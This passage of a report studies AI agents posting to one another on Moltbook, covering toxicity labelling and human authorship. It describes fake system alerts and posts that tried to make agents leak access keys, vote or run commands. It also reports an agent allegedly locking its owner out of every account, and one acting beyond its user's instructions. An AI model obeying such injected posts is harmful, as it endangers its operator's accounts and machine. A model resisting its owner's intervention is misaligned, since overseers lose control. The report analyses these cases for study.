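# AI systems that post, blog and reply to one another, and how they spread constructive and destructive views

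## How AI agents came to post and reply to one another

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks in several steps. Since early 2026, well over a hundred thousand of them have written posts and comments for other agents to read and answer. Many post on forums built for agents, where people are only allowed to watch. Others publish blogs or run accounts on platforms made for people. Agents often post messages that no person has checked.

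### Models, agents and scripted bots

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on text that produces text by predicting what comes next. It gives every possible next fragment a probability, picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process. On its own, an LLM cannot open a web page or keep information from one conversation to the next. Anything meant to influence its output must be in the text it receives, called its context.

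An agent is an LLM connected to tools and memory so that it can act in several steps without a person approving each one. The Associated Press distinguishes agents from chatbots by their ability to perform tasks on a person's behalf. The connecting software gives the model a list of commands, checks its output for one of them, runs it and adds the result to the context, where it shapes the next step. When an agent "replies to a post", a program has fetched the post, combined it with instructions for the model, and sent the model's output to the site through an API, the interface by which one program sends commands to another. The operator is the person or organisation that sets up the agent and owns its accounts.

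Automated accounts are much older than agents. A scripted bot follows rules its programmer wrote in advance, such as posting the weather at seven or answering every mention of a keyword with a fixed sentence, so anyone who reads the code can predict its posts. An agent's code determines when it runs and which actions it can take, but the wording, and often the decision to post at all, comes from the model and the text in its context, some of which strangers wrote. An agent's next post may well depend on what it has just read, whereas a scripted bot can repeat a claim many times but will not change what it posts next after reading one.

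The distinction is less clear in practice. A short script can call an LLM once for each comment and do nothing else. The wording is new each time, but the rule for posting is as fixed as the weather bot's.

### Forerunners

Programs had talked to one another in public for some years before 2026. On SubSimulatorGPT2, a section of Reddit that opened in 2019, each account ran a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, which the section's creator had trained further on the posts of one Reddit community. The accounts imitated those communities in threads with each other. They had no tools and no memory beyond the thread. In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues put 25 "generative agents" in a simulated town and gave each one a written record of its experiences and a routine for drawing conclusions from that record. According to the summary in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents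 in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang and colleagues, 2026), rumours spread and relationships formed, mainly because of these memory and reflection routines and much less because of the characters' opening descriptions. On Chirper.ai, a Twitter-like site also from 2023, people described a character and a model then posted in its name.

One team or company ran each of these systems. In 2026, participants began to come from outside. They had different operators and models, and many had access to their operators' files and accounts.

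### Moltbook, from launch to late 2026

The free agent program OpenClaw made this possible. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released it in November 2025, and older sources call it Clawdbot or Moltbot. It runs continuously on the operator's own computer or server, takes instructions through messaging apps, and works with whichever LLM the operator picks.

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a forum for such agents. The law firm Goodwin (2026), which advised the company Octane AI on the later sale of the site, names Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr as its creators. The site is laid out like Reddit, and agents post in topical communities called submolts, comment on posts, and vote. Officially, only agents may write, but in the first weeks people could post too, and an exposed database let outsiders take over agents' accounts. In February the site added a test meant to keep people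 out.

Growth was very fast, and much of it did not last. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) gathered 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days, up to 9 March. The number of agents active each day rose from about 200 to more than 15,000 in early February, and comments peaked that week at 2.2 million in a single day. Of the 53,809 agents with at least five actions, 92.7% were last active more than two days before the collection ended. That cut-off is strict, since an agent that posted once a week could easily count as gone. But the largest group of agents that stopped posting or commenting was last active around 1 and 2 February, more than a month before the end, so the main finding does not depend on the cut-off.

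Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying the site, according to the Associated Press' *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). DW reported that Schlicht and Parr would join Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's advanced AI unit, and that neither side had disclosed the price. Neowin reported that the deal was due to close before the end of the month and that the founders were due to start on 16 March.

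Moltbook was still running in the autumn, though a small group of accounts had come to dominate it. For *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), the Brazilian magazine Exame sampled 24,538 posts through the public API on 1 October. Ten accounts wrote 52% of the sampled posts from June to September, while the ten busiest during the viral phase had written 6%. One account wrote 1,251 of the 12,225 posts in the later period. The site listed more than 33,000 communities by then, but 80% of the recent posts were in "general". The sharpest change came from June onwards, three months after Meta bought the site, and Exame does not attribute it to Meta.

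How large Moltbook is depends on which of three counts a writer has in mind:

- **Registered agents** are accounts that exist. Registration takes a single API call without any authentication, as Zerhoudi and colleagues describe it, so one script can create a great many. Tom's Guide's *Meta just snapped up Moltbook, the ‘Reddit for AI’* gave 2.8 million at the time of the sale, and Exame found 2.92 million on 1 October.
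- **Owner-verified agents** are accounts that a person has claimed by confirming an email address and publishing a code on X. Tom's Guide put them at just under 200,000 in March. By October there were 214,000, or 7.3% of the registered total.
- **Active agents** are those that researchers saw doing something. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted about 185,000 across more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

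The first two figures come from the site itself. Both barely changed between March and October, which suggests that most sign-ups happened in the first six weeks. The third counts everyone who was ever active in the data, so it is a poor guide to how many agents are active on an ordinary day. Verification shows only that a person is behind an account, not who or what wrote the posts.

Rivals to Moltbook have appeared, but there is little evidence that anybody uses them. ClawBeat's *dont Show HN:made a better Moltbook(Meta) alt. for agents* (2026) describes The Collectives, a site with discussion boards for agents that was announced in October as an improvement on Moltbook. The description is a machine-written summary of the site's own pitch and doesn't show how much traffic the boards get.

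### One cycle of an OpenClaw agent

A person first directs an agent to Moltbook's skill file, a page of instructions on how to register and use the site. The agent registers, receives an access key, and sends its owner a link for claiming the account. The skill file also includes an instruction to add one item to the agent's list of recurring tasks. Zerhoudi and colleagues explain that the agent then regularly fetches a second file from Moltbook's server and follows it step by step. Moltbook can therefore change what thousands of agents do on their next visit by editing that file, and no operator has to agree to the change or even notice it.

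The cycle begins with a timer called the heartbeat. In the version OpenClaw documented in the spring of 2026, the program sent the model a fixed message when the timer fired, telling it to read the checklist in HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, not revive tasks from earlier chats, and reply with a set acknowledgement word if nothing needed attention. The program did not send the message if the agent was busy, if the hour fell outside a window the operator had set, or if the checklist was empty, because every run costs money.

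Next the program assembles the context from several files. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) identifies AGENTS.md, which holds the working rules, as the main file governing behaviour. SOUL.md describes the persona, IDENTITY.md gives a name and self-description, and MEMORY.md keeps preferences and lasting facts, though only for private sessions. The persona file typically sets out "core truths", personality traits and safety limits, according to *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the software. The same study notes that OpenClaw can record which skills an agent had available and the skill text that the model received. An investigator with access to the operator's machine, unlike a reader of the forum, may therefore be able to reconstruct much of the context behind a post.

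With these files in place, the agent fetches Moltbook's checklist and then the feed of recent posts. The model takes the persona, the rules, some memory and a set of posts as input and produces the next piece of text. That text may be a comment, a vote, or a command to publish a post with a title, a body and the name of a community. It may also be the acknowledgement word, in which case nothing appears on the site. Moltbook receives only the finished message, because the model usually runs on a server belonging to the operator or to a model company.

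Last, the agent saves the time of the visit, so that it can tell at the next heartbeat whether another visit is due, and any notes that its rules call for. The sources seem to contradict each other on how much else is kept, but both arrangements they describe exist. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that Moltbook agents have no persistent memory across sessions. Wilson and colleagues, who ran thirteen agents on the site, kept one continuous session for each, and the software summarized older material whenever the context filled up. By default, OpenClaw ran each heartbeat inside the agent's main conversation with its full history, but an operator could choose a fresh session every time, which cut the text sent to the model from around 100,000 tokens (word fragments) to between 2,000 and 5,000. An agent run this way has almost no memory of its earlier visits. This matters for any claim that agents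 on Moltbook "change their minds", since an agent without the history has no earlier view in its context to revise.

### Thirty minutes or four hours

Some accounts of Moltbook say agents visit every 30 minutes, while others say every four hours or more. The accounts differ mostly because they describe the site at different times. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files and found that the site shortened its check-in interval from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February 2026, so differing descriptions from launch week and mid-February can both be right.

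An agent's visits to Moltbook depend on two timing rules. OpenClaw wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default, or every hour for operators who log in with an Anthropic account. Under Moltbook's instructions, the agent should then visit the forum if enough time has passed since its last check. Before 5 February, an agent on default settings would have woken about eight times for each visit. Operators can override OpenClaw's schedule entirely. Wilson and colleagues triggered their agents about 400 times in a week, or about once every 25 minutes.

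In the week after the change to more frequent visits, the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%, and the median wait for a first comment rose from 36 to 51 seconds. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to so many new posts that comments could not keep up. That is plausible, but new agents were also arriving in large numbers, and the site capped newcomers' activity three days after the change, so the shorter interval between visits cannot fully explain the results.

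The busiest accounts fit neither figure. Among the 100 most active accounts still running in March, median gaps between actions were under four minutes. One account had logged 58,995 actions with a median gap of about a hundredth of a second, which is too fast for a program to read a feed and compose a considered reply. Exame found three accounts in its sample that posted at very regular intervals of roughly three minutes, although the site's public limit was one post per half hour. These accounts look much more like the scripted loops described earlier, with or without an LLM supplying the words, than like agents running on a heartbeat. A handful of accounts write half of the recent posts, so much of what a visitor to Moltbook sees may not have come from the cycle described above.

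OpenClaw has since removed the heartbeat as a separate feature. According to *Heartbeat migration*, its guide for people upgrading later in 2026, ordinary scheduled jobs have replaced the heartbeat, and the running program no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md. A new installation still gets one proactive check every 30 minutes, which the operator can edit or permanently delete. The agent follows much the same sequence as before, but the schedule is now stored in a job that the operator can inspect, along with its run history.

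### Where the operator's wishes enter

An operator can tell an agent to post a specific message. The operator also shapes all of the agent's messages, without deciding on each one, by picking the model, writing the persona and working rules, granting or withholding tools, and setting the schedule.

Wilson and colleagues tried to measure how much SOUL.md changes an agent's behavior. They put thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week. In one part of the experiment, they compared a default agent with four agents given different personas in SOUL.md, keeping the model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and every other file the same. The default agent averaged 92 words per post or comment. "Explainer", which was cooperative and talkative, averaged 261, and "Oracle", which was told to speak rarely and with certainty, averaged 9. "Contrarian" used phrases of disagreement such as "however" or "I disagree" 32.7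 times per hundred sentences, compared with 10.8 for the default. The personas also affected where agents took part. Explainer was active in nine communities, while "Mirror", an agreeable and reserved character, was active in four.

Changing the model had less effect than changing the persona file, which the study concludes has the greatest influence. With the default persona and four other models, average length ranged from 96 words (GPT 5.4) to 216 (Claude Opus 4.7), and the disagreement rate ranged from 13.6 to 20.2.

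That conclusion is tentative. Each setting had only one agent, so the experiment cannot show how much two Contrarians would have differed from each other. The personas were extreme by design, so clear effects were to be expected, such as terse writing from an agent told to be terse. The wake-up message also told the persona agents to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", while the message in the model comparison did not mention the file, which probably exaggerates the persona's relative influence. The experiment provides good evidence that a paragraph in a text file can make an agent argumentative, but these measures all concern style, so they do not show whether the paragraph also determines which views the agent ends up promoting.

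Agents get instructions from Moltbook as well as from their operators. The site's files tell them when to visit and what to do there. Around 1 March, the site rewrote its checklist to make replying to activity on an agent's own posts the first priority, and added a line against posting merely because time had passed. Daily posts fell by 48%, according to a count by Zerhoudi and colleagues. An agent that has permission to edit its persona file can also write its own instructions, which is why Wilson and colleagues withheld that permission.

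An agent given general instructions may also do specific things its user never asked for. In February 2026 a computer science student said he had set up an OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and to connect to agent sites. He later found that it had made him a profile on MoltMatch, an experimental dating service for agents, and was screening possible partners. He had never told it to do that, though he had given it the tools and very broad instructions.

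### The same cycle with a blog attached

The same cycle can produce a blog instead of forum posts if the agent has a publishing tool, meaning a command that adds a page to a website or sends text to a blogging service. The timer fires, the persona file sets the writing voice, a skill file contains the publishing instructions, and the memory file can list earlier posts so that the agent does not repeat itself. An agent with several tasks can run them on separate schedules. OpenClaw's spring documentation gave the example of checking email every half hour and a calendar every two hours, and a daily essay could be scheduled the same way. The model can still return the acknowledgement word and publish nothing.

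An agent writing a blog is exposed to much less outside influence than one posting on a forum. A blog has no feed unless the operator connects one, so the agent writes from its persona, its notes and whatever it finds by searching. No site gives it a checklist or limits how often it may post. The agent sees readers' replies only if the operator has connected a comment section or an inbox. The operator also has to set up any human review, for instance by having the agent save drafts to a folder and withholding the command to publish. An agent's blog will probably reflect its operator's set-up more closely than its forum posts do, and drift less toward what others are posting.

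### Constructive and destructive content

In the rest of this report, constructive content means posts that correct errors, share practical knowledge, warn of dangers or support cooperation. Destructive content means posts that deceive, defraud or harass others, or that urge hostility or harm. Much of what agents write is neither, including most greetings, advertisements and musings about consciousness. An opinion is not destructive just because it is unpopular.

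No study of agent forums sorts posts into exactly "constructive" and "destructive", and the labels used instead do not match those categories neatly. Zerhoudi and colleagues use a five-step scale (safe, edgy, toxic, manipulative and malicious) borrowed from Jiang and colleagues, who also studied Moltbook. They class 39.2% of about 2.5 million posts and comments as safe. But "safe" means neutral discussion without risk or attacks, so it covers both a bare hello and a correct repair for a broken tool, and only the repair is constructive. "Manipulative", at 17.3%, includes flattery used as pressure, appeals to fear and anti-human rhetoric, some of it much closer to harm than the rest.

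Two human experts labelled 44,376 posts. Software then compared numerical representations of the text and gave every other item the label of the group it most resembled. A warning that quotes a scam can resemble the scam, so the software may give it the same label.

Manik and Wang, as summarised by Zerhoudi and colleagues, found language that prompts the reader to act in about 18% of 39,026 posts. That category would include both instructions for installing a security fix and instructions for sending a stranger the keys to a cryptocurrency wallet.

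## What agents say on their own forums

The most detailed counts of what agents write to one another come from Moltbook's first three weeks, from late January to mid-February 2026. Most of what they wrote was greetings, musings and technical notes. In two studies, a little over 18% of posts insulted, manipulated or tried to exploit their readers, but a single operator probably wrote more than half of those posts in one of the studies. People could also post on the site then, so "agents" here means accounts registered as agents.

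### Nine topics and five levels of toxicity

For *Humans welcome to observe*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 44,411 posts, from the site's launch to the end of 31 January, to label each with one topic and one level of toxicity. Two annotators first independently labelled 100 posts from a random sample of 381. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when two people always agree, was 0.82 for topic but only 0.44 for toxicity. After the annotators discussed the disputed cases and rewrote the definitions, kappa for toxicity rose to 0.75. It was 0.71 on the rest of the sample.

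GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, then labelled the same 381 posts and matched the human labels 91.86% of the time. The researchers had it label the whole collection and dropped a few posts it could not process, leaving 44,376. Zerhoudi and colleagues later built on a labelled set of exactly this size, which seems to be the same one. If so, GPT-5.2 rather than human experts produced nearly all of its labels.

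| Level | What it covers | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Normal discussion without risk or attacks | 32,399 | 73.01% |
| Edgy | Irony, exaggeration, mild provocation | 3,733 | 8.41% |
| Toxic | Harassment, insults, hate speech | 4,634 | 10.44% |
| Manipulative | Flattery as pressure, appeals to fear, demands for obedience, anti-human rhetoric | 2,977 | 6.71% |
| Malicious | Scams, leaks of private data, instructions for abuse | 633 | 1.43% |

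The check against human labels is weakest for malicious posts. They make up 1.43% of posts, so a random sample of 381 should contain about five, too few to tell how often GPT-5.2 misses a scam or mistakes a warning about scams for one.

Socializing was the largest topic, at 32.41% of posts. Many agents first posted a greeting or a check-in. The "viewpoint" category, which covers abstract opinion and philosophy, was second at 20.34%, followed by technology (11.80%), the agent's own identity (11.08%), promotion of projects (9.96%) and economics (9.03%), much of it about crypto tokens. Spam, politics and a residual category made up the last 5%. In a typical identity post, an agent called Minou wrote that it had come online a few hours earlier and asked others what they found weirdest about existing.

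Press coverage at the time suggested that agents talked mainly about consciousness, but whether that is right depends on how the posts are sorted. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used software to group the titles of 106,136 English posts into 150 clusters, which two of the researchers sorted into six themes. The largest theme was consciousness and identity, at 30.87%. That is almost three times the identity share in Jiang and colleagues' data, but Jiang's team included philosophy in a separate viewpoint category, and their identity and viewpoint categories together make up 31.4%. A third team found that, among posts with more than 50 comments, about a quarter were about building and running agents and only about 5% were about ethics and identity.

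### Rates and counts

Of the Moltbook topics Jiang and colleagues report, politics had the lowest share of safe posts, at 39.74%. But there were only 624 political posts, so they accounted for about 376 of the 11,977 posts that were not safe, or roughly 3%.

| Topic | Posts | Rate not safe | Number not safe | Share of all unsafe posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 624 | 60.26% | about 376 | 3.1% |
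| Technology | 5,237 | 6.89% | about 361 | 3.0% |
| Viewpoint | 9,028 | 49.76% | about 4,492 | 37.5% |
| Socializing | 14,384 | 28.21% | about 4,058 | 33.9% |

Technology had almost as many unsafe posts as politics, even though 93.11% of its posts were safe, because it was more than eight times as large. Deleting every political post would have removed about 3% of the unsafe posts, along with about 248 harmless ones.

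Malicious posts, by contrast, were most common in economics, where they made up 6.34% of 4,009 posts. That is about 254 posts, or 40% of all the malicious posts in the collection. Economics is therefore a good place to start looking for scams, but banning the topic would be a poor idea because nearly 94% of its posts were not malicious.

### The hour when two thirds of posts were harmful

A good part of the large numbers for viewpoint and socializing comes from one hour. Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on 31 January, 66.71% of posts on Moltbook (4,995 of roughly 7,490) were toxic, manipulative or malicious by Jiang and colleagues' labels.

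The same researchers also searched for near-duplicates by converting each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouping posts whose numbers were very close. The largest group had 4,535 posts, all by an account called Hackerclaw, which repeated slogans such as "AI Agents United – No more humans" despite the half-hourly limit on posts.

*When Agents Talk* (2026), a later paper from the AI security company 10a Labs, reports that Hackerclaw published 4,999 posts in one minute, at 16:06 UTC. Half an hour later, Hackerclaw and a second account, thehackerman, published another 1,019 within two minutes. 10a Labs thinks one operator probably ran both accounts. If its counts are comparable with those of Jiang and colleagues, the two accounts published about four fifths of all posts in that hour. The two bursts were large enough to account for all 4,995 harmful posts, though neither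 team matched the labels to individual posts.

This one hour contained 3,987 toxic posts, 86% of all the toxic posts in the collection. Without that hour, the toxic share falls from 10.4% to about 1.8%, and the share of posts with any of the three harmful labels falls from 18.6% to about 8.8%. The hour also accounted for a third of all viewpoint posts and more than a fifth of socializing posts, so the high unsafe rates for those topics partly reflect a repeating script.

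The number of posts is a reasonable measure of what a reader of the feed would have seen, but measuring how common a view is among agents requires counting authors. Five thousand copies of a slogan from one account are evidence of only one operator's choice. They may not even express an opinion, since the posts also offered to trade upvotes.

One account made 4,999 posts in one minute, which is hardly contagion and is explained much more simply by a script. Jiang and colleagues instead compare the hour to deindividuation, the loss of personal judgement that psychologists describe in crowds. They point out that a manifesto titled "We Did Not Come Here to Obey" had appeared less than an hour before, and on their reading, anti-human rhetoric may have stirred up the agents that read it.

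Busier hours were also generally more harmful (a correlation of 0.77). A single extreme hour cannot explain this, because the correlation is just as high when it uses only the rank order of the hours. But changes in the site over time may explain it. The quiet hours came mostly in the first days, when agents posted greetings and the whole site had 39 posts a day. By 31 January it had 37,420 a day, and the newcomers included people selling tokens and running scams. The data cannot separate the effect of a larger crowd from the effect of who had joined it.

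### Malicious posts and the accounts behind them

10a Labs studied 228,684 posts from about 39,500 accounts, dated 28 January to 13 February, a longer period than Jiang and colleagues covered. Its staff used an LLM to separate benign posts from the rest, then to label each remaining post toxic, manipulative or malicious, using the most severe label that applied. The staff reviewed about 400 posts by hand to refine the LLM's instructions, and a cybersecurity specialist checked the posts it had flagged as malicious.

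By this method, 18.28% of posts were harmful. Manipulative posts made up 12.88% of the total, toxic posts 3.70% and malicious posts 1.48%.

The overall figure is very close to the total for the same three levels in Jiang and colleagues' data, 18.6%. The match is less reassuring because the two results are not independent. 10a Labs defines its classes in nearly the same words, and its data include the January posts that Jiang's team had already labelled. 10a Labs also found almost twice the manipulative share and about a third of the toxic share. Part of the difference comes from the flood, which makes up a smaller share of a larger collection. Part is probably due to labelling, since 10a Labs found that its reviewers and the model disagreed most often about manipulation, and warns that the class may include too many posts. The malicious share differs least, at about one post in seventy in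 both studies. Zerhoudi and colleagues reported a safe share of 39.2%, much lower than in either study. Results vary so much between methods and periods that a headline figure for "harmful content on Moltbook" means little unless the reader knows how it was produced.

Some of the 3,378 malicious posts imitated official system notices to get agents to vote for a post or follow an account. Others asked agents to reveal access keys, offered skill files from unknown sources, or promised cheap access to a model through a stranger's server, which could then read everything the agent sent. The most dangerous tried to get an agent to run commands on its operator's computer. These posts often appeared in ordinary discussions of tools and automation, where an agent looking for help would come across them.

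10a Labs had software group the malicious posts by similarity and counted the accounts behind each of the 74 groups. The pattern is uneven:

- Two accounts wrote all 207 posts in the largest group, which advertised automated trading signals.
- Two accounts also wrote the 181 posts in the next group, which predicted the collapse of civilisation.
- In the third, 112 accounts posted one cryptocurrency scam link each.
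- A group on the theft of access keys had 100 posts from 85 accounts.

One persistent account can fill a group, as with the trading signals, and a site can stop it by removing that account. The 112 single posts are harder to interpret because they may come from many unrelated scammers or from one person who registered 112 accounts, which Moltbook's open registration made easy. The group names may also be imprecise, because software derived them from keywords. A prediction that civilisation will collapse does not fit 10a Labs' own definition of malicious content, which covers technical attacks and scams, even if the prediction is false or alarming.

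10a Labs identified two coordinated campaigns, both on 31 January and both from Hackerclaw and thehackerman. The slogan flood came to 5,295 posts. The other campaign had 1,884 posts over about four hours, each combining a friendly greeting ("Hello all! happy to be here") with a fake system message designed to make agents upvote and follow. Moltbook introduced its test for agents later, in February. The company did not check whether any agent obeyed, so its figures measure how much hostile material agents could encounter, not how much damage it did.

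### Technical help and security warnings

Nobody has built a helpfulness scale to match the toxicity scale, so the extent of constructive posting has to be inferred from topic counts. Li and colleagues grouped posts by theme and found that 21.99% (23,340) dealt with building and repairing software, 8.04% (8,534) with security threats and 5.40% with helping the agent's owner. In a typical technical post collected by Jiang and colleagues, an agent reported that Moltbook rejected comments sent with a valid access key, explained how to reproduce the fault and suggested a fix. Agents also described scanners they had built to check other people's skill files.

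*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) sorts 231,080 posts from three weeks on the site by keyword, after removing spam. About 15% were procedural, such as tutorials and accounts of how an agent had built something, and just under 5% concerned security. Between the first eleven days and the last week, the procedural share grew from 14.8% to 18.3% and the security share from 4.4% to 5.4%, while the average number of comments per post fell from 31.7 to 1.7.

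Some of these posts drew a lot of attention early on. In one, which received 76,384 comments, an agent wrote that its owner, a family doctor, had asked for a daily medical newsletter he could listen to on his commute, and described the tool that turned it into a podcast. In another, which received 112,796 comments, an agent warned that another agent had scanned all 286 skills on a skill-sharing site and found one, disguised as a weather tool, that stole access keys. The warning was constructive because it identified a specific danger and the check that revealed it.

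The counts are rough. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by largely the same team, searched only titles for procedural keywords, in a smaller set of posts from the first twelve days, and found them in 6.1%. The later paper used a different list of words and found more than twice that share for almost the same period, but it left over 40% of posts without any category. Keywords are especially unreliable for security, because "exploit", "malicious" and "attack" appear in both warnings and attackers' advertisements, so the 5% must include some of each.

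Moltbook deleted 57,093 posts in mid-February, most of them automated attempts to create crypto tokens, so studies that collected their data afterwards show less spam than the agents encountered. 10a Labs collected its data on 12 and 13 February, and its total is close to the number of posts that remained after the deletion.

A label such as "procedural" also does not show that the advice works. Readers had little to check the advice against. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that more than 80% of the links agents shared led back to Moltbook's own pages, and that links to Wikipedia or research papers were extremely rare.

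### Replies that agree, add or caution

A forum can correct bad advice only if somebody replies to it. In their peer-learning paper, Chen and colleagues sorted 138 comments from five threads by hand, with good agreement between two coders (kappa 0.78). The largest group, 22%, only confirmed that a post was valuable. Another 18% added to the post's idea. For instance, when one agent explained smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) as databases with permissions, another replied that it treated outside services the same way. In 12%, the agent applied the idea or said it was saving it to its notes. Another 19% were spam, 8% were questions, and 5% told another agent off for spam or noise.

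These percentages rest on very few comments, since five per cent of 138 is about seven. The team also chose the threads, two of them hugely popular tutorials, and read only the first 25 to 30 comments in each. The paper shows that such replies exist on Moltbook, but we can't safely infer from it how common they are. The team also cautions that a comment that looks like learning may only reflect a model's habit of agreeing and elaborating. An agent that writes "saving this" may not have saved anything.

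In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) asked more directly whether agents caution one another. They classed a post as "action-inducing" if it contained at least one word or phrase that prompts action, such as "run", "must" or "how to", and about 18% of posts did. They then used keywords to sort 5,712 comments into endorsement, caution, toxicity and everything else. Action-inducing posts drew a larger share of cautioning replies than other posts did, and slightly less endorsement. Toxic replies were rare on both kinds of post. Manik and Wang take this as a sign that agents selectively regulate risky instructions without human moderators.

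The finding is encouraging, but the method gives it only weak support. A post counts as action-inducing if it contains a single "must", and a reply counts as cautioning if it contains a word like "unsafe" or "risky". If one agent posts that everybody should check their skill files and another replies that unsigned files are indeed risky, the post is classed as a risky instruction and the reply as a rebuke, even though the two agents agree. Technical posts probably contain both more commands and more talk of risk, which alone could explain at least some of the difference. Manik and Wang show the size of the shift only in a chart, and they could not see whether any agent had followed an instruction or been dissuaded from following it.

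Votes give a little independent support. One of the ten most downvoted posts in Jiang and colleagues' data dared agents to run a command on their own machines. Unlike most of the other nine, it had not also received a huge number of upvotes. But it received only 100 downvotes on a site with thousands of active agents.

Most comments on Moltbook do not answer other comments. In the three-week study, Chen and colleagues found that 93% of 1.55 million comments were separate responses to the original post. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) describes the site as closer to a collection of blogs than to a social network. A dangerous instruction may well have a caution posted under it, but the caution rarely starts an exchange in which the author has to defend the advice.

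### Little anger, but a quarter of posts not safe

Li and colleagues ran an emotion model over 106,136 posts and found anger in only 1.59% of them and disgust in 0.33%, while 79.85% were neutral. Jiang and colleagues studied the same site over nearly the same dates and classed 27% of posts as other than safe. These results can both be right, because the first method measures emotion and the second measures safety.

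An emotion model estimates which feeling a post's wording expresses, while a toxicity scale like the one Jiang and colleagues used also takes into account what the post is trying to get its reader to do. One malicious post in their collection imitated a system alert and told agents to publish their access keys in a reply or be disconnected. It reads like a routine IT notice and contains no anger. Another post, manipulative but quite cheerful, invited readers to join a church whose token holders would be spared when the machines rose up. The greeting campaign of 31 January combined "happy to be here" with an attempt to hijack the reader. Anger would be expected only at the scale's toxic level, which covers 10.44% of posts, most of them from the hour of the flood. Another 8.41% of posts were rated "edgy", and these were mostly boasts.

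The remaining differences are technical. Li and colleagues' model gave each post only its most likely label, out of six emotions and neutral, so it usually labelled a mildly irritated post neutral. Their collection ran to 4 February and was more than twice as large, so the flood made up a smaller share of it. The choice of tool also has a large effect. Chen and colleagues used a method that adds up fixed scores for positive and negative words, and rated 20 to 21% of comments as negative, about twice the 9.94% that Li and colleagues found for posts. Comments may have been harsher than posts, but a word list also counts "attack" or "risk" as negative in a comment that politely discusses security.

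For the same reason, neither kind of emotional score is much use for telling constructive posts from destructive ones. In Li and colleagues' data, the security theme, which includes the warnings about stolen keys, was the most negative of the six and had the highest share of fear. Of its posts, 12.51% were rated negative, compared with 8.84% of posts about tokens and trading. A filter that removed negative posts would have removed a larger share of the warnings than of the sales talk.

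## How much of it people wrote

Counts of Moltbook posts include everything published by accounts registered as agents, but people wrote or ordered an unknown share of it. This matters a great deal for claims about what agents do by themselves. If a person dictates a manifesto against humanity and an agent posts it, the post shows what that person wanted to publish and that the model didn't refuse. For some other purposes, authorship makes no difference. As 10a Labs points out in *When Agents Talk*, a post that tricks an agent into giving up its access keys does the same damage whoever wrote it.

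AI Safety Newsletter's *Moltbook Exposes Risky AI Behavior* reports that in the first weeks, an agent with the simple goal "save the environment" spammed other agents with green advice, then allegedly locked its owner out of every account when the owner tried to intervene. If this happened as told, the agent resisted human control, but the owner may have made the story up.

In an interview with Fortune (2026), Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, distinguished three kinds of content: text a person wrote, text an AI wrote, and text an AI wrote on a topic a person had set. All three look the same on the site.

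### How people got in

The easiest way for people to control what appeared was to tell an agent what to post. Daily Dot describes an X user who published screenshots of the instructions that made a bot announce a plan to "overthrow humanity". Researchers at the Norwegian laboratory Simula identified "AdolfHitler" and "TheHackerMan" as the most prolific manipulators on Moltbook. The second name matches one of the two accounts behind the flood of slogans on 31 January. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, the researcher Riegler says such agents "were instructed to have this behaviour", and their names alone make that likely.

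A person could also post without an agent. In early February, the Wired journalist Reece Rogers did this by copying the commands that the site gives to agents and sending them himself. The cloud security company Wiz found in *Hacking Moltbook* that an ordinary web request was enough to post, and that Moltbook could not distinguish an AI from a person with a script. The test that the site added later in February did not fully prevent this, since a person can solve it by hand or pass it to an LLM.

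For Moltbook's first few days, people could post as somebody else's agent. 404 Media reported on 31 January that an exposed database let anyone take over accounts on the site, and Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* adds that its reporters had confirmed that the agents' access keys were readable. Wiz found the same fault independently and was able to edit an existing post. Moltbook closed the last of the holes by 01:00 UTC on 1 February. A post from before then may therefore have been written or altered by a stranger. None of these reports estimates how often that happened.

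Finally, one person could run many accounts. Wiz found about 17,000 human owners in a database of 1.5 million registered agents, or 88 agents for each owner, and concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ratio is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because registration was so open that a few people may account for most of the total, and most registered accounts never posted. A later count found that 55,932 accounts had written something by 10 February, about three for each of the 17,000 owners. The ratio also doesn't show how much the owners wrote, since they may dictate every post or never look at them, however many agents they have.

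### The viral screenshots

Much of the early alarm came from screenshots that appeared to show agents planning to talk in private. Live Science's *What is Moltbook?* quotes Stewart's findings on the three that had spread furthest. Two led back to the accounts of people marketing AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that did not exist. Reason (2026) adds that the owner of the bot that proposed a language for agents was selling an "AI-to-AI messaging app".

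The missing post is a clear case of fabrication. The other two are less certain, since a commercial motive makes it likely that the owner ordered the post but doesn't prove it. People picked these three screenshots for being shocking, so they are weak evidence about the millions of posts and comments that nobody shared.

### Measuring the gaps between posts

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026), a researcher at Tsinghua University's business school, tried to estimate human involvement across the whole site. Li reports that the Network Contagion Research Institute, a group that tracks manipulation online, had already examined about 47,000 posts from the first three days and called their attribution "fundamentally ambiguous". Li thought the timing of posts could give a clearer answer, because an agent running on its heartbeat timer should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person is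 likely to prompt it at irregular times.

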